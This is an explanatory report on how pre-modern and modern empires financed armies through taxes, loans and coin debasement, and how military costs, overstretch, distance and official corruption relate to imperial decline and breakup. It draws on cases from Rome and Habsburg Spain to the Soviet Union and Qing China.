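# Military Costs, Debt and Debased Coin in the Breakup of Empires

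## How did empires pay for themselves, and what could they do when money ran short?

For most of recorded history, an empire's largest expense was its army. Many historians have used this to explain why empires collapsed: the army came to cost more than the economy could support, the ruler borrowed or debased the coinage to keep paying it, and eventually the provinces broke away. Rome and Spain are the usual examples. In the third century AD, Roman emperors took nearly all the silver out of their coins while invaders and rival emperors were breaking the empire apart. The Habsburg kings of Spain, who also ruled Naples, the Low Countries and much of the Americas, stopped payment on their loans seven times between 1557 and 1647. It is an open question whether a future AI system that governed a territory, with machines to produce its goods and no soldiers to pay, would avoid this problem.

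An empire that overspends may run short of money and leave soldiers and creditors unpaid. It may lose rank as other powers outgrow it. Or it may break up, which here means losing large territories to independent or rival rulers. These are separate outcomes, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. The French monarchy's debts helped to bring on the revolution of 1789, but France did not break up. The historian Ferguson (2025) warns in *Ferguson's Law* that heavy debts undo great powers, but he means that they lose rank, which can happen without any loss of territory. Because this report is about breakup, poverty or decline counts as evidence only where it led to breakup.

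### The ruler's budget

In any year a ruler's accounts obey one identity:

taxes and tribute + new loans + seigniorage = military spending + civil spending + debt service

Tribute is what defeated or subject peoples pay. Seigniorage is the issuer's profit when a coin's face value exceeds the cost of making it. Debt service is interest plus scheduled repayments. A ruler's revenue and borrowing together equal his spending, including debt service, even in bad years, because a ruler who leaves his troops unpaid has in effect borrowed from them without asking. A ruler is in a fiscal squeeze when his necessary spending exceeds what taxes, loans and coining can supply.

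One more term makes the identity easier to use. The primary surplus is revenue minus all spending other than debt service, with seigniorage counted separately. Rearranging gives:

new loans + seigniorage = debt service − primary surplus

A ruler whose primary surplus matches his debt service can therefore stop borrowing and leave the coinage alone. In *Fiscal Consequences of the US War on COVID*, Hall and Sargent (2025) apply the same arithmetic over many years. If debt cannot grow forever relative to the economy, what the government owes today must equal the present value of its future primary surpluses and seigniorage. A war lowers expected surpluses. In their model, the government can restore the balance by planning more seigniorage, and so more inflation, in later years; by letting prices jump at once, which reduces the real value of its debt; or by changing taxes and spending. Borrowing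 does not restore the balance because it only postpones payment. The model describes a state with paper money and leaves out open default, which medieval and early modern kings often used.

### Why soldiers took most of the money

Most people in these empires grew food and ate most of what they grew. Keith Hopkins tried to quantify this for Rome in a 1980 essay. *Afterword* (Jongman 2017) credits that essay with starting a new way of writing Roman economic history. Hopkins supposed that 80 to 90 per cent of the labour force were peasants. He took a population of 54 million, allowed each person the equivalent of 250 kg of wheat a year for bare subsistence, added a third for seed, and priced wheat at 3 sestertii for 6.55 kg. (The sestertius was a Roman coin and unit of account.) This gives a minimum output of about 8,200 million sestertii a year. A 10 per cent tax on that would raise about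 820 million, and he thought the army cost over 400 million. Every input is a guess, as Hopkins admitted, and real output must have been higher than the minimum. He concluded that the state took well under a tenth of what its subjects produced.

Empires usually spent most of their revenue on the military, and had little else to spend it on. Hopkins counted about 150 senior administrators in the Roman provinces, one for every 350,000 to 400,000 people, while southern China in the twelfth century had one for about every 15,000. Castile supplied most of Spain's revenue. According to Drelichman, in *European State Finance (1348 to 1700)*, the only public good the crown provided there was justice, and more than 90 per cent of spending went to the military. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, put the military share of spending at 75 to 91 per cent in eighteenth-century Prussia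 and 62 to 89 per cent in England between 1690 and 1800. In France it fell from 93 per cent in the 1650s to 25 per cent in 1788, when the monarchy was struggling with its debts. Khan, in *The warfare state*, cites a history of Song China that puts the military share at about 80 per cent, even though the dynasty was known for its civilian character.

Eloranta and Hoffman report that the Ottoman Empire and seventeenth-century China took far less tax per head than western European states did. They suspect that rulers of very large states had trouble controlling their tax collectors. A big empire could therefore be rich in total but have little to spend on each mile of frontier. Because the army took most of the budget, no ruler could pay for a serious war by cutting court spending.

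### Four ways to meet a shortfall

Some rulers could spend a hoard or seize the estates of rich subjects, but neither source lasts. Otherwise, rulers could raise taxes, borrow, debase the coinage or cut their commitments. Ferguson observes that a heavily indebted state has to choose whom to disappoint: bondholders, soldiers, taxpayers, or people who live on public salaries and payments.

**Raising taxes** covers the expense immediately and leaves no debt, but it depends on the cooperation of the people who collect the money. Roman emperors set a sum for each town and left the town councillors, who were prosperous landowners, to divide it up. Any increase therefore threatened the privileges of the men who collected it. Hopkins knew of at most one emperor in the first two centuries AD who raised the general rate. A Castilian king needed the votes of the Cortes, the assembly of the cities. Charles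 V bribed or bullied its members into approving his journey to accept the crown of the Holy Roman Empire, and several cities rebelled, expecting to have to pay for his ambitions. Peasants near subsistence also have little more to give, and a large enough increase drives some of them off the land.

War did not force every state into the same tax system. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) compared early modern European revenues and found that representative governments raised more in urban, trading economies, while authoritarian ones raised more in farming economies. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* offers one reason assemblies could help a ruler: elites who trusted the budget were more willing to grant taxes, and investors were more willing to lend.

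**Borrowing** spreads the cost of a war over the years that follow it. It needs lenders, and as far as Hopkins could tell, the Roman state never borrowed from private people or institutions. Modern states rely heavily on loans. Hall and Sargent (2022) estimate in *Three world wars* that after the United States entered the First World War, taxes covered 21 per cent of the extra cost and new interest-bearing debt covered 74 per cent. For the Second World War, taxes covered 30 per cent and debt 46 per cent.

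Money borrowed to cover a shortfall has to be repaid later with interest. If the interest rate is higher than the growth rate of revenue, and the primary surplus (revenue minus all spending except interest) is too small, debt grows faster than the state's ability to pay it. Eighteenth-century Britain brought taxes and spending back into line after each of its big wars. In France the gap persisted until Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, the old national assembly, to deal with it. A ruler who cannot close the gap may default, either by failing to pay on the agreed terms or by forcing bondholders to exchange their debt for new debt on worse terms. Default saves him money at the bondholders' expense, but the next lenders charge him more for the risk.

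**Debasing** means issuing coin with less precious metal at the same face value. A mint could mix in more copper, which lowers the fineness (the share of a coin's weight that is precious metal), or strike lighter coins. Volckart (2017), in *Premodern Debasement*, also counts a decree that raises the official value of an unchanged coin, since this too reduces the amount of metal per unit of money.

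Rulers could raise money by debasing their coins. Merchants sold silver to the mint, which struck it into coins with a higher face value than it had paid for the silver. The difference covered copper, fuel, labour and the mint master's income, and the ruler took the rest as seigniorage. By putting less silver in each coin, the mint could make more coins from the same bar, so it could offer merchants a better price while the ruler still kept more. After Henry VIII of England debased his silver coins in the early 1540s, the output of the mint in the Tower of London rose ninefold in four years. Frederick II of Prussia covered about a third of his spending in the Seven Years War through debasement.

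Rolnick, Weber and Velde, in *The Debasement Puzzle*, found it hard to explain why merchants brought in more silver when people at least sometimes valued coins by weight. Volckart answers that a merchant only had to find somebody who would take the coins at face value. This was easy because testing a coin's purity took at least a touchstone, a set of needles and some training, and labourers who suspected their wages often had no power to refuse them. The mercenaries whom the Teutonic Order, then ruler of Prussia, hired against Poland discovered the debasement in 1521, after they had marched off with their pay and found that nobody wanted it.

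Once the public notices that the coin has been debased, prices rise. People on fixed pay lose, as do lenders to whom the ruler owes a fixed number of coins. The ruler also loses wherever the law fixes a tax as a sum of money, because his subjects pay it in debased coin. Many of Castile's minor taxes dwindled in real value this way during the inflation of the seventeenth century. Paper money can harm creditors in a similar way. By 1951, US Treasury bonds were worth, in real terms, 70 per cent of their value before the Second World War.

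**Cutting commitments** saves money and needs no one's consent except that of the soldiers, who may be the most dangerous people to offend. The harm comes later, from abroad. Ferguson, who writes mainly about modern great powers, argues that rivals see lower military spending as a sign that aggression has become easier, and that they usually fill the gap left by a sudden withdrawal. This is also the only response in which a ruler may give up territory himself.

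### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empire has revenue of 100 a year. It spends 70 on its army, 15 on its court and 15 on debt service, which is interest at 10 per cent on a debt of 150. The primary surplus is 100 − 85 = 15, which exactly covers the debt service, so the budget balances. A three-year war then raises the army's cost to 100 a year. Total spending rises to 130, leaving the ruler 30 short each year. Closing the court would cover half of that shortfall.

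Suppose he raises taxes. If his subjects pay 130 for three years, the war leaves no debt and he can return to the old rate in the fourth. But if collectors hold money back and some peasants abandon their fields, the increase might bring in 30 in the first year, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. He then ends the war owing his soldiers 30, about five months of the peacetime army's cost.

The table shows the effects of borrowing and debasement. It assumes that the interest rate on borrowing stays at 10 per cent. When the ruler debases the coinage, he melts down each year's taxes and mints as many coins from the metal as he needs, at no cost. A year later, prices, soldiers' pay and court expenses rise in proportion to the silver lost, while debt service stays at 15 coins.

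| Year | New loans | Debt service when borrowing | Silver left in the coin, taxes fixed at 100 coins | Silver left in the coin, taxes rising with prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (war) | 30 | 15 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 (war) | 33 | 18 | 47% | 61% |
| 3 (war) | 36 | 21 | 18% | 49% |
| 4 (peace) | 10 | 25 | 4% | 49% |

The borrower is still 10 short after the fighting stops, because debt service has risen from 15 to 25. A permanent tax rise of 10 would close the gap, and so would cutting army spending to 60. If he does neither and lenders keep lending, debt service overtakes army spending in the twenty-second year, though they would probably stop well before then. A default that halved the interest would cut debt service to about 12.5 and let him balance his budget, at least until he needed to borrow for another war.

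Debasement seems harmless in the first year, when the ruler turns 100 coins into 130 and prices have not yet risen. In the second year the army costs 130 coins, but taxes still bring in 100, which contain only 77 per cent of the silver they used to. If taxes stay fixed, the debasement continues even in peacetime. If the ruler can raise taxes along with prices, the coin loses half its silver during the war and the debasement then stops. Most of the damage depends on the tax system and on whether the landowners who run it will collect the larger sums. Bondholders lose in both cases. By the third year their 15 coins buy what 7 bought before the war, or 9 if taxes have risen with prices.

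Finally, the ruler might give up a frontier district. If it paid 5 in taxes and an army costing 65 can hold the shorter frontier, his remaining revenue of 95 covers the army and the 30 that goes to the court and creditors. If the district paid 20, he has 80 left, with only 50 for the army. That is less than he spent on it in peacetime, and a nearby enemy has just gained a district, so he is more likely to lose a second district than he was to lose the first.

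## What does the imperial overstretch thesis claim, and has it held up?

Great powers have rarely given up commitments soon enough. The British historian Paul Kennedy based a general account of their decline on this observation in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), a history of the leading states since 1500 that sold about two million copies. He called the problem "imperial overstretch" and wrote that American interests and obligations abroad had become "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously".

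Overstretch in this sense differs from a fiscal squeeze, because a government can balance its budget and still have promised to defend more places than its forces could hold at once. It can keep those promises as long as its enemies do not all attack together and its allies help. Kennedy thought the United States was unlikely ever to have to defend everything at once and alone, but he worried that the gap between its commitments and its forces would widen.

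### Why commitments outlast the wealth that paid for them

Kennedy sets out the reasoning in his *Introduction*. Economies grow at different speeds, partly because new technology helps some countries more than others. Atlantic trade after 1500 enriched some European states far more than the rest, and steam power later favoured countries with coal and metals. A fast-growing country can afford a large army and fleet, though at first it may prefer to get richer, as the United States did in the 1890s. Over the next half-century it acquires foreign markets, allies, bases and perhaps colonies, all of which need protection. By then other countries are growing faster. The old leader still has its commitments, but its share of the world's wealth has shrunk and the rivals it must deter are stronger.

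Only relative wealth matters in this argument. The Dutch were richer in the mid-eighteenth century than a hundred years earlier, but they were a lesser power because France and Britain had gained more. Britain was far wealthier in the 1980s than in Victorian times, but its share of world output had dropped from about 25 per cent to about 3.

A leader in this position usually spends more on defence. Spain spent much more on its army in the 1630s and 1640s than in the 1580s, when Castile's economy was healthier. British defence spending was far higher in 1910 than in 1865, yet the British felt less secure. According to Kennedy, some of the extra money comes out of investment, so the economy grows more slowly, taxes rise, and people quarrel more bitterly over how to spend what is left. The next increase in defence spending falls on a weaker economy. The invented empire of the previous section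 had a fixed revenue whatever it spent on soldiers, but in Kennedy's account military spending reduces later revenue.

Kennedy called the link between economic and military strength "hardly surprising" and named an 1833 essay by the Prussian historian Leopold von Ranke as an early model, but he claimed that economic and military historians had both neglected the story. He also denied that economics settles everything, since geography, morale, alliances and skill in battle all count. In the eighteenth century, for example, the Dutch provinces were the richest part of Europe and Russia the poorest, yet the Dutch fell and the Russians rose. He was more confident about long wars between coalitions, which the side with more productive resources had repeatedly won. In an interview from the late 1980s, which appears in American Heritage's *Is America Falling Behind?* (2025), he said he was wary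 of "grand designs" in history but saw a pattern in how a dominant country's commitments outgrow its economy.

### What he expected of America and Japan

Kennedy estimated that the United States held 40 per cent or more of the world's wealth and power in 1945. He expected that share to drift down towards a "natural" level of perhaps 16 or 18 per cent, based on the country's size, population and resources. Its commitments had not shrunk to match. In 1985 it had 520,000 servicemen abroad, substantially more than the British Empire had kept overseas in peacetime at its height. The defence budget had nearly trebled since the late 1970s, but the number of people on active duty had risen by only 5 per cent. During its first term, the Reagan administration spent over 75 per cent more on new aircraft than its predecessor but got only 9 per cent more planes, so the average plane cost about 60 per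 cent more.

Kennedy advised American leaders to let the decline happen slowly and to avoid policies that brought short-term gains but long-term harm. He also repeated a warning that the national debt might reach $13 trillion by 2000, though he added that lower interest rates would reduce the figure. The debt in 2000 was under $6 trillion.

Kennedy's forecasts fared badly over the following decade. Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, pointed out that the American economy grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year from 1983 to 1989 and 3.6 per cent from 1992 to 1999, and that the federal deficit turned into a large surplus. Kennedy had expected economic power to keep shifting towards Japan and China, but Japan went into a slump that lasted through the 1990s. Although he had called Japan's position delicate and vulnerable in *The Japanese Dilemma*, the danger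 he described was a change in international circumstances, whereas the slump began with a collapse in domestic share and land prices.

Kennedy declined to answer Nau in 2001 and suggested that another decade or more would give a fairer test. On China, the longer test favoured Kennedy. Nau had written that Chinese growth was slowing to 3 or 4 per cent and that unemployment, corruption and unrest might cripple the country, but China became the world's second-largest economy. Kennedy (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, judged that China threatened American primacy in a way that neither the Soviet Union nor Japan had. He also admitted that his book might have come too late if it had been published three years later, in 1991.

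American commitments lasted through all of this. Kennedy observed in *The Power Game* that, two decades after the book, the United States accounted for just over half of the world's defence spending, a share no earlier power had come close to. A country can evidently sustain an unusually large military role for a long time if its economy is large enough.

In *Was Paul Kennedy Right?*, Porter (2015) defends Kennedy's long-run forecast but concedes that he missed the internet boom, the Asian financial crisis and the speed of the Soviet collapse. Porter also sets out the objections of the political scientists Joseph Nye and Samuel Huntington. They argued that predictions of American decline had a poor record, that defence spending does not always drain an economy, and that the United States leads willing partners through alliances and markets, whereas older empires seized land. They also thought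 Kennedy left too little room for choice and chance. Porter replies that Kennedy put great weight on the decisions of American leaders. Kennedy had also counted the allies' resources, and found that the countries opposed to Moscow had far more in total than the Soviet side. Willing partners make a commitment cheaper but do not remove it, because an ally still expects help when attacked.

Another critic, the economist and former presidential adviser Rostow, in *Beware of Historians Bearing False Analogies*, accused Kennedy of forcing British history onto America. Kennedy had partly anticipated this, writing that the comparison with Britain was poor if it ignored the difference in scale, since a country of America's size would remain a major power even after shrinking to its natural share.

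Relative decline was very likely whatever Washington did, which makes the thesis harder to test. A country that holds two-fifths of the world's wealth while most of its competitors lie in ruins will lose some of that share once they rebuild. Kennedy's forecast also allows a lag of decades between economic and military decline, so a decade of evidence cannot refute it or do much to confirm it. Evidence could more sharply test the claim that military spending itself speeds up the decline.

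### Does military spending slow growth?

Kennedy was less certain about this than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the evidence on defence spending and growth was mixed, since large government contracts can stimulate an economy and weapons research has civilian uses. The United States had spent more of its national output on defence under Eisenhower (10 per cent) and John F. Kennedy (9 per cent) than it did in the 1980s (about 7 per cent), but Paul Kennedy argued that in those earlier years its share of world production had been about twice as large and its industries had faced less competition. He thought the American share of manufacturing was bound to fall if American engineers designed weapons while Japanese and West German engineers designed goods for the world market.

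An example with invented numbers gives a sense of how large the effect could be. Say an economy would grow by 3 per cent a year, but its government permanently moves 3 per cent of output from investment to the army. If every 100 invested would have added 10 to annual output, growth drops to 2.7 per cent, and after fifty years the economy is about 14 per cent smaller than it would have been. Over the same period, a rival that starts at the same size and grows at 5 per cent a year becomes 2.6 times as large as an economy growing at 3 per cent. In this example, the leader falls behind mostly because the rival grows faster, which would have happened even if the leader had no army.

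A heavier burden that moved 10 per cent of output from investment to the army would cut growth to 2 per cent and leave the economy a quarter smaller after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. If the government instead pays for its soldiers by taxing consumption, and people invest as much as before, growth in this example does not change. When workers and factories are idle, as many were in the United States in 1940, military orders can raise output by putting them to work.

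History since 1987 offers only rough evidence. The American economy grew quickly both in the 1980s, when defence spending was rising, and in the 1990s, when it was falling. By 1997, according to the chapter *Understretch*, defence spending was 3.4 per cent of output in the United States, 2.7 per cent in Britain and 1.6 per cent in Germany, the lowest shares since the 1920s. Supporters of Kennedy can read the American boom of the 1990s as a peace dividend, but Japan's economy stagnated despite decades of very low defence spending.

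Economists have compared many countries at once, but after several decades they still disagree about whether military spending helps or hurts growth on average. A government whose economy is booming can afford more weapons, which makes military spending look good for growth. A country at war often has a large army and a shrinking economy, which makes military spending look worse than it is, since the fighting does much of the damage. Even without these distortions, an average across such different countries would be a poor guide to what happens when a state devotes a sixth of its output to the military for decades.

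Another objection, from Steven Hayward in Reason's *Past Our Prime?*, is that if defence spending drains the economy, Kennedy should have asked what welfare spending does, because every Western country spent far more on it. This is a fair point about the mechanism, since any government spending that displaces investment has the same arithmetic effect, whether it goes to soldiers or pensioners. Military spending differs because a government facing stronger rivals may feel it has no choice. *Understretch* adds that a rich country can make the opposite mistake and spend too little on its forces to achieve its aims.

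### Who gains from an empire that costs too much?

Kennedy thought that leaders of overstretched states found it hard to cut back because each commitment had seemed sensible when they took it on, and because dropping any one of them created new risks. For the United States, he also blamed lobbyists, short election cycles and quarrels between government departments.

The political scientist Jack Snyder explained overexpansion mainly by domestic interests. Generals, arms makers, colonial officials and settlers each gain a great deal from one part of an expansionist policy, while the cost to any single taxpayer is small. These groups support each other's projects in return for support for their own. The state can end up with more enemies and more territory than any one group wanted, and all of the groups have reason to tell the public that expansion makes it safer. Snyder's theory explains how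 a rising power can overreach well before any relative decline sets in, as Germany and Japan did in the first half of the twentieth century.

An unelected ruler may have even less reason to hold back. *Understretch* points out that a war can be rational for a ruling elite if the elite takes the profits while people without a vote bear the costs. A war the empire cannot afford can therefore still be in its ruler's interest, and an empire can overstretch itself without anybody at the top having miscalculated. Some wars also paid for themselves. After its victory in 1871, the new German Empire imposed an indemnity on France worth four times the previous year's Prussian defence budget.

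### Why did the Soviet Union break up?

When Kennedy's book appeared, the Soviet Union still looked secure. Kennedy wrote that its problems were probably much greater than America's and that armaments were weakening its economy. Within four years the Soviet Union had split into fifteen states. Its collapse seems to fit his argument better than any other modern case, and also shows the argument's scope most clearly.

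Nobody knew exactly what the Soviet armed forces cost. The published defence budget left out most of the spending, and planners set the prices of weapons. Until 1976 the CIA put military spending at 6 to 8 per cent of national output. It then raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 per cent, mainly because it had learned that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so the same tanks and missiles took about twice the resources it had thought. In the 1980s it favoured about 15 to 17 per cent, and some outside economists thought the true share was above 20. They disagreed partly about the size of the economy, since the same military spending is a larger share of a smaller economy. Even the CIA's figure was about twice the American share.

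A military burden of that size, kept up for decades, could do serious damage, because it took the best engineers, machine tools and materials in an economy that was short of all three. Soviet growth slowed, and Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses one view that the decline of the whole system became plain only in the early 1980s. But central planning also wasted resources in civilian industry. If a new tractor factory produced tractors that nobody wanted, moving steel from tanks to tractors would have achieved less than the military share suggests.

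Nau also argues that empire and foreign wars cannot have been the main cause of Russia's decline, because the decline continued after Russia had got rid of both. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since in the 1990s Russia was also dismantling its planned economy and losing its old trade with the other republics. Either could have caused a slump, whether or not the military burden had been doing harm.

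Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, did what Kennedy advised overstretched powers to do. He sought arms agreements with the United States and announced a cut of half a million troops in 1988. In 1989 he withdrew from Afghanistan and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in the army. The cost of the old commitments was a strong reason for these decisions, so the military burden helps to explain why Moscow gave up its outer empire of allied states.

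The Soviet Union itself broke up in a different way. It consisted of fifteen republics, each with its own borders, parliament and ministries, and a right to secede that had existed only on paper. About half the population was not Russian. Nationalist dissent had revived in the western republics in the 1960s without seriously threatening the regime. In 1989 and 1990 Gorbachev allowed contested elections, and nationalists won control of several republican parliaments. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Three months later the Russian republic, by far the largest, declared that its laws overrode Soviet ones.

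Fiscal trouble still contributed to the breakup, but by then it was also partly a result of it. The Soviet budget deficit grew from about 2 per cent of output in 1985 to about 9 per cent in 1988. Oil prices had fallen, a campaign against drinking had cut the revenue from alcohol, and Gorbachev was spending more on investment. The state bank covered the gap by creating money. Because the government held most prices down, the extra money caused shortages in the shops before it raised prices. The shortages made Moscow less popular in the republics. In 1991, with the breakup already under way, Russia and other republics withheld taxes they owed to the central government, which worsened its final fiscal squeeze.

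Even then the outcome was open. In March 1991 about three-quarters of voters in a referendum backed keeping a reformed union, though six republics refused to hold the vote officially. In August, hardliners tried to seize power, but some army units refused to act against the crowds in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. The failed coup destroyed what was left of the central government's authority. In December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and a week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

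Nau concludes that the loss of legitimacy was decisive in the Soviet collapse. The balance of military power between the superpowers had changed little since 1970, but in 1991 Soviet citizens would not fight to preserve their government. He is not entirely consistent, because he also writes that American military spending bankrupted the Soviet Union. The two claims can fit together if economic failure was one reason the government lost its legitimacy. Suri (2024) gives more weight to timing and decisions. In his account of the end of the Cold War, long-standing pressures for change gained limited influence once a crisis had weakened old beliefs, and most policymakers did not foresee where their choices would lead.

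A comparison with other communist countries also counts against the military explanation. Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which broke up between 1991 and 1993, had far smaller military burdens than the Soviet Union, but like it they were federations of national republics. Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria were unitary states that went through the same loss of faith in communism, and all four kept their borders. North Korea has spent a very large share of its small output on its army for decades and remains intact. Three federations are a small sample, and they influenced each other. Still, the breakups match political structure much more closely than defence spending.

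The arms burden probably helped cause the Soviet reforms, which made the breakup possible. If the military had cost half as much, Gorbachev might have had less reason to reform quickly. But if he had kept the elections under control, or had been willing to use the army on a large scale in 1990, the union might have survived for years as a poor and overarmed state.

### From relative decline to breakup

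Kennedy defined overstretch in terms of a state's ability to protect its interests against other powers, and he did not offer a theory of breakup. His definition does not cover whether a province wants to leave, or whether it has leaders and institutions that could govern it afterwards. He wrote in his introduction that the book was not about theories of empire or how empires keep control of their subjects. When he explained why the United States would not disintegrate like the Roman and Austro-Hungarian empires, he wrote that its population was presumably too homogeneous, a reason unrelated to defence budgets.

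Decline can still make breakup more likely. A state with fewer resources is more likely to lose a long war, and defeat can destroy an empire, as it did Austria-Hungary in 1918. A poorer government also has less to offer provincial elites for their loyalty, and it may be unable to pay the troops who would put down a revolt. But for decline to lead to breakup in these ways, there must also be an enemy strong enough to take territory or a province ready to secede. The Dutch Republic was no longer a first-rank power by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet its seven provinces were still united.

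## Why might the cost of holding territory outrun the revenue from it?

Kennedy argued that an empire can run short of money because its rivals have grown faster. Several theorists have argued instead that size itself strains an empire's finances. A larger empire collects more tax, but it also has to supply soldiers further from the capital and rely on officials whom the ruler can hardly watch. But it has less frontier to defend per square mile of territory, which saves money. Whether conquest pays in the long run depends on how large these effects are.

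### Strength lost on the way to the frontier

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding modeled how military strength declines with distance. *Geography and Technology of Conflict* (Anderton and Carter 2012) explains that he adapted economic theories about firms competing over space. In the model, two rivals are located on a line, each with a home base such as a capital city or a rebel's mountain hideout. Each is strongest at home and gets weaker with every mile, at a rate Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. The border lies where the two are equally strong.

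Suppose that A has a strength of 100 at its capital and B has 60 at its own, that the capitals are 1,000 miles apart, and that each side loses 5 for every 100 miles from home. Both have a strength of 55 at a border 900 miles from A's capital. If B's strength at home grows to 80, the border moves to 700 miles from A's capital, even though A is no weaker. If B stays at 60 but better roads halve the loss for both sides, A has a strength of 75 at B's capital, so B can hold no territory. A could achieve the same at the original rate of loss by raising its strength at home above 110. Military Strategy Magazine includes this possibility in its account of Boulding's diagram.

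*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2018) models players deciding how hard to fight for each place. A player pays a fixed cost to enter a contest, and any effort beyond that costs more the farther away the place is. If the fixed cost is high enough, the more distant player cannot expect to recover it and stays out, so the nearer one holds the place alone. Volunteers in a laboratory mostly behaved as the model predicted, even when they did not know how their effort would affect their share. The experiment supports Boulding's reasoning but cannot show how quickly any real army's strength fell with distance.

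A ruler can often hold distant territory by spending more. Each soldier on a remote frontier costs more to feed, because pack animals and their drivers eat part of the food they carry. The ruler also needs more soldiers there, because reinforcements take longer to arrive. If the cost per soldier and the number of soldiers per mile of frontier both rise in proportion to distance, the cost per mile rises with the square of the distance.

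### A circular empire

The following illustration uses that assumption and invented numbers. The empire is a circle with a radius of R miles and its capital at the centre. Each square mile yields r coins a year, and each mile of frontier costs cR² coins a year. The area is πR² and the frontier is 2πR miles long, so:

revenue = πrR²

frontier cost = 2πR × cR² = 2πcR³

surplus = πrR² − 2πcR³

One more mile of radius adds about 2πrR to revenue and 6πcR² to cost. These amounts are equal at R = r/(3c), where the surplus is largest. The surplus reaches zero at R = r/(2c). With r = 6 and c = 0.001, the best radius is 2,000 miles and the empire breaks even at 3,000.

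The table gives amounts in millions of coins a year. In its last column, every mile of frontier costs a flat 4,000 coins, the cost per mile at a radius of 2,000 when c = 0.001.

| Radius in miles | Revenue | Surplus, c = 0.001 | Surplus, c = 0.0015 | Surplus, flat cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 9.4 | −6.3 |
| 1,333 | 33.5 | 18.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 75.4 | 25.1 | 0 | 25.1 |
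| 2,500 | 117.8 | 19.6 | −29.5 | 55.0 |
| 3,000 | 169.6 | 0 | −84.8 | 94.2 |

At the best radius, defending the frontier uses two-thirds of the revenue, whatever the values of r and c. An empire can therefore spend most of its budget on its army without being too large.

If c rises by half, perhaps because an enemy has acquired better cavalry, an empire that stopped at 2,000 miles only breaks even, with nothing left for the court or creditors. Its best radius is now 1,333 miles. Shrinking to that radius would mean giving up 56 per cent of its land, and the surplus would still be less than half of what it was. Railways, telegraphs and perhaps automated production have the opposite effect because they raise r or lower c.

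### Costs that rise after the conquests stop

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin gave several reasons why the cost of holding territory should rise over time. He argued that a state expands until further expansion would cost as much as it brings in. After that, the cost of keeping its position tends to grow faster than its ability to pay. According to the summary of his chapter *Equilibrium and Decline* (1981), that cost includes troops, payments to allies and the expense of maintaining the international economy.

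Gilpin argued that for most of history, the best weapons and methods of war became more expensive, and an empire's neighbours gradually copied them. A poor people on the frontier could also put everything above bare subsistence into fighting. The empire therefore had to keep improving its army just to hold the same territory. As its people grew richer, fewer of them wanted to be soldiers, and recruits demanded more pay.

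At the same time, people at every level of society came to expect a higher standard of living. As in Kennedy's account, the extra spending reduced investment and slowed growth. Gilpin's example was the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, which raised land taxes to pay for its fleets and armies. The taxes made food more expensive, so workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive in foreign markets.

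Gilpin presented these as general tendencies that he had not tested scientifically. He conceded that the share of income spent on protection had fallen in the modern world, and that imperial China and Britain had each renewed their economies several times before declining. The pressures he describes are plausible, but his theory is hard to refute because he can explain an empire's recovery by saying that something else offset the tendency.

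The archaeologist Joseph Tainter extended the idea of diminishing returns beyond armies in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He used "complexity" to mean the number of different parts in a society, such as specialised occupations and levels of government. Societies become more complex as they add officials, public works and garrisons to solve problems, and they tend to use the cheap and effective solutions first. The first granaries in a province may prevent most famines, while a later layer of inspectors prevents only a little theft, yet the inspectors and their supervisors need salaries every year. Eventually taxpayers pay more for each new layer and get less from it. The state then has little in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion, and people in some regions may decide they would be better off without it.

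Tainter uses "collapse" to mean a rapid loss of complexity, so an empire could break up into several elaborate kingdoms without collapsing in his sense. There is also no agreed way to measure complexity or everything a society gets from it, which makes it hard to show that returns were falling before a particular collapse rather than just infer it afterwards.

### Officials who keep the taxes

A ruler can also lose revenue to his own tax collectors. Tuan-Hwee Sng's *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011) models this problem and tests the model on China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). In the model, the emperor sets a tax rate, and local officials add a surcharge that they keep. Each official raises the surcharge until the extra income no longer justifies the extra risk of punishment. Peasants revolt if the tax and surcharge together exceed some limit. The emperor cannot see exactly what his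 officials take, so he has to keep the official tax low to avoid a revolt.

An official with more output in his district gains more from each percentage point of surcharge, so he takes a larger share as the economy grows. If peasants will tolerate a total burden of 40 per cent of output, and the surcharge is 10 per cent when a district produces 100, 20 per cent at 200 and 30 per cent at 300, the emperor can take 30, 20 and 10 per cent respectively. His revenue rises from 30 to 40 and then falls back to 30, while the officials' takings grow from 10 to 40 to 90.

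In Sng's model, the emperor can punish officials only so harshly. Because his information is poor, he would sometimes punish honest officials, and they would leave the service if the penalties were too severe.

Distance makes supervision harder. When rebels captured the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. Sng found that around 1820 both the land tax per head and the number of counties per square kilometre fell with distance from Beijing, after he allowed for population density. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, two earlier capitals, had little or no such effect on the number of counties, which makes it less likely that the Qing had merely inherited the pattern.

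Sng cites an estimate that in the early nineteenth century the average county magistrate took an extra 30,000 taels of silver a year in unofficial income. For about 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million the state received in tax silver. The state's revenue would have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685, but only 2.3 per cent in 1848.

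Much of that fall reflects population growth, though revenue also shrank in real terms after a peak in the early eighteenth century. The land tax was a nearly fixed sum of silver per plot, so inflation reduced its value. Sng thinks corruption would have forced the emperor to cut taxes if inflation had not done so. But revenue would have declined in a similar way if the emperor had simply found it awkward to raise a customary tax, so the evidence from different regions supports Sng's theory better than the decline over time does.

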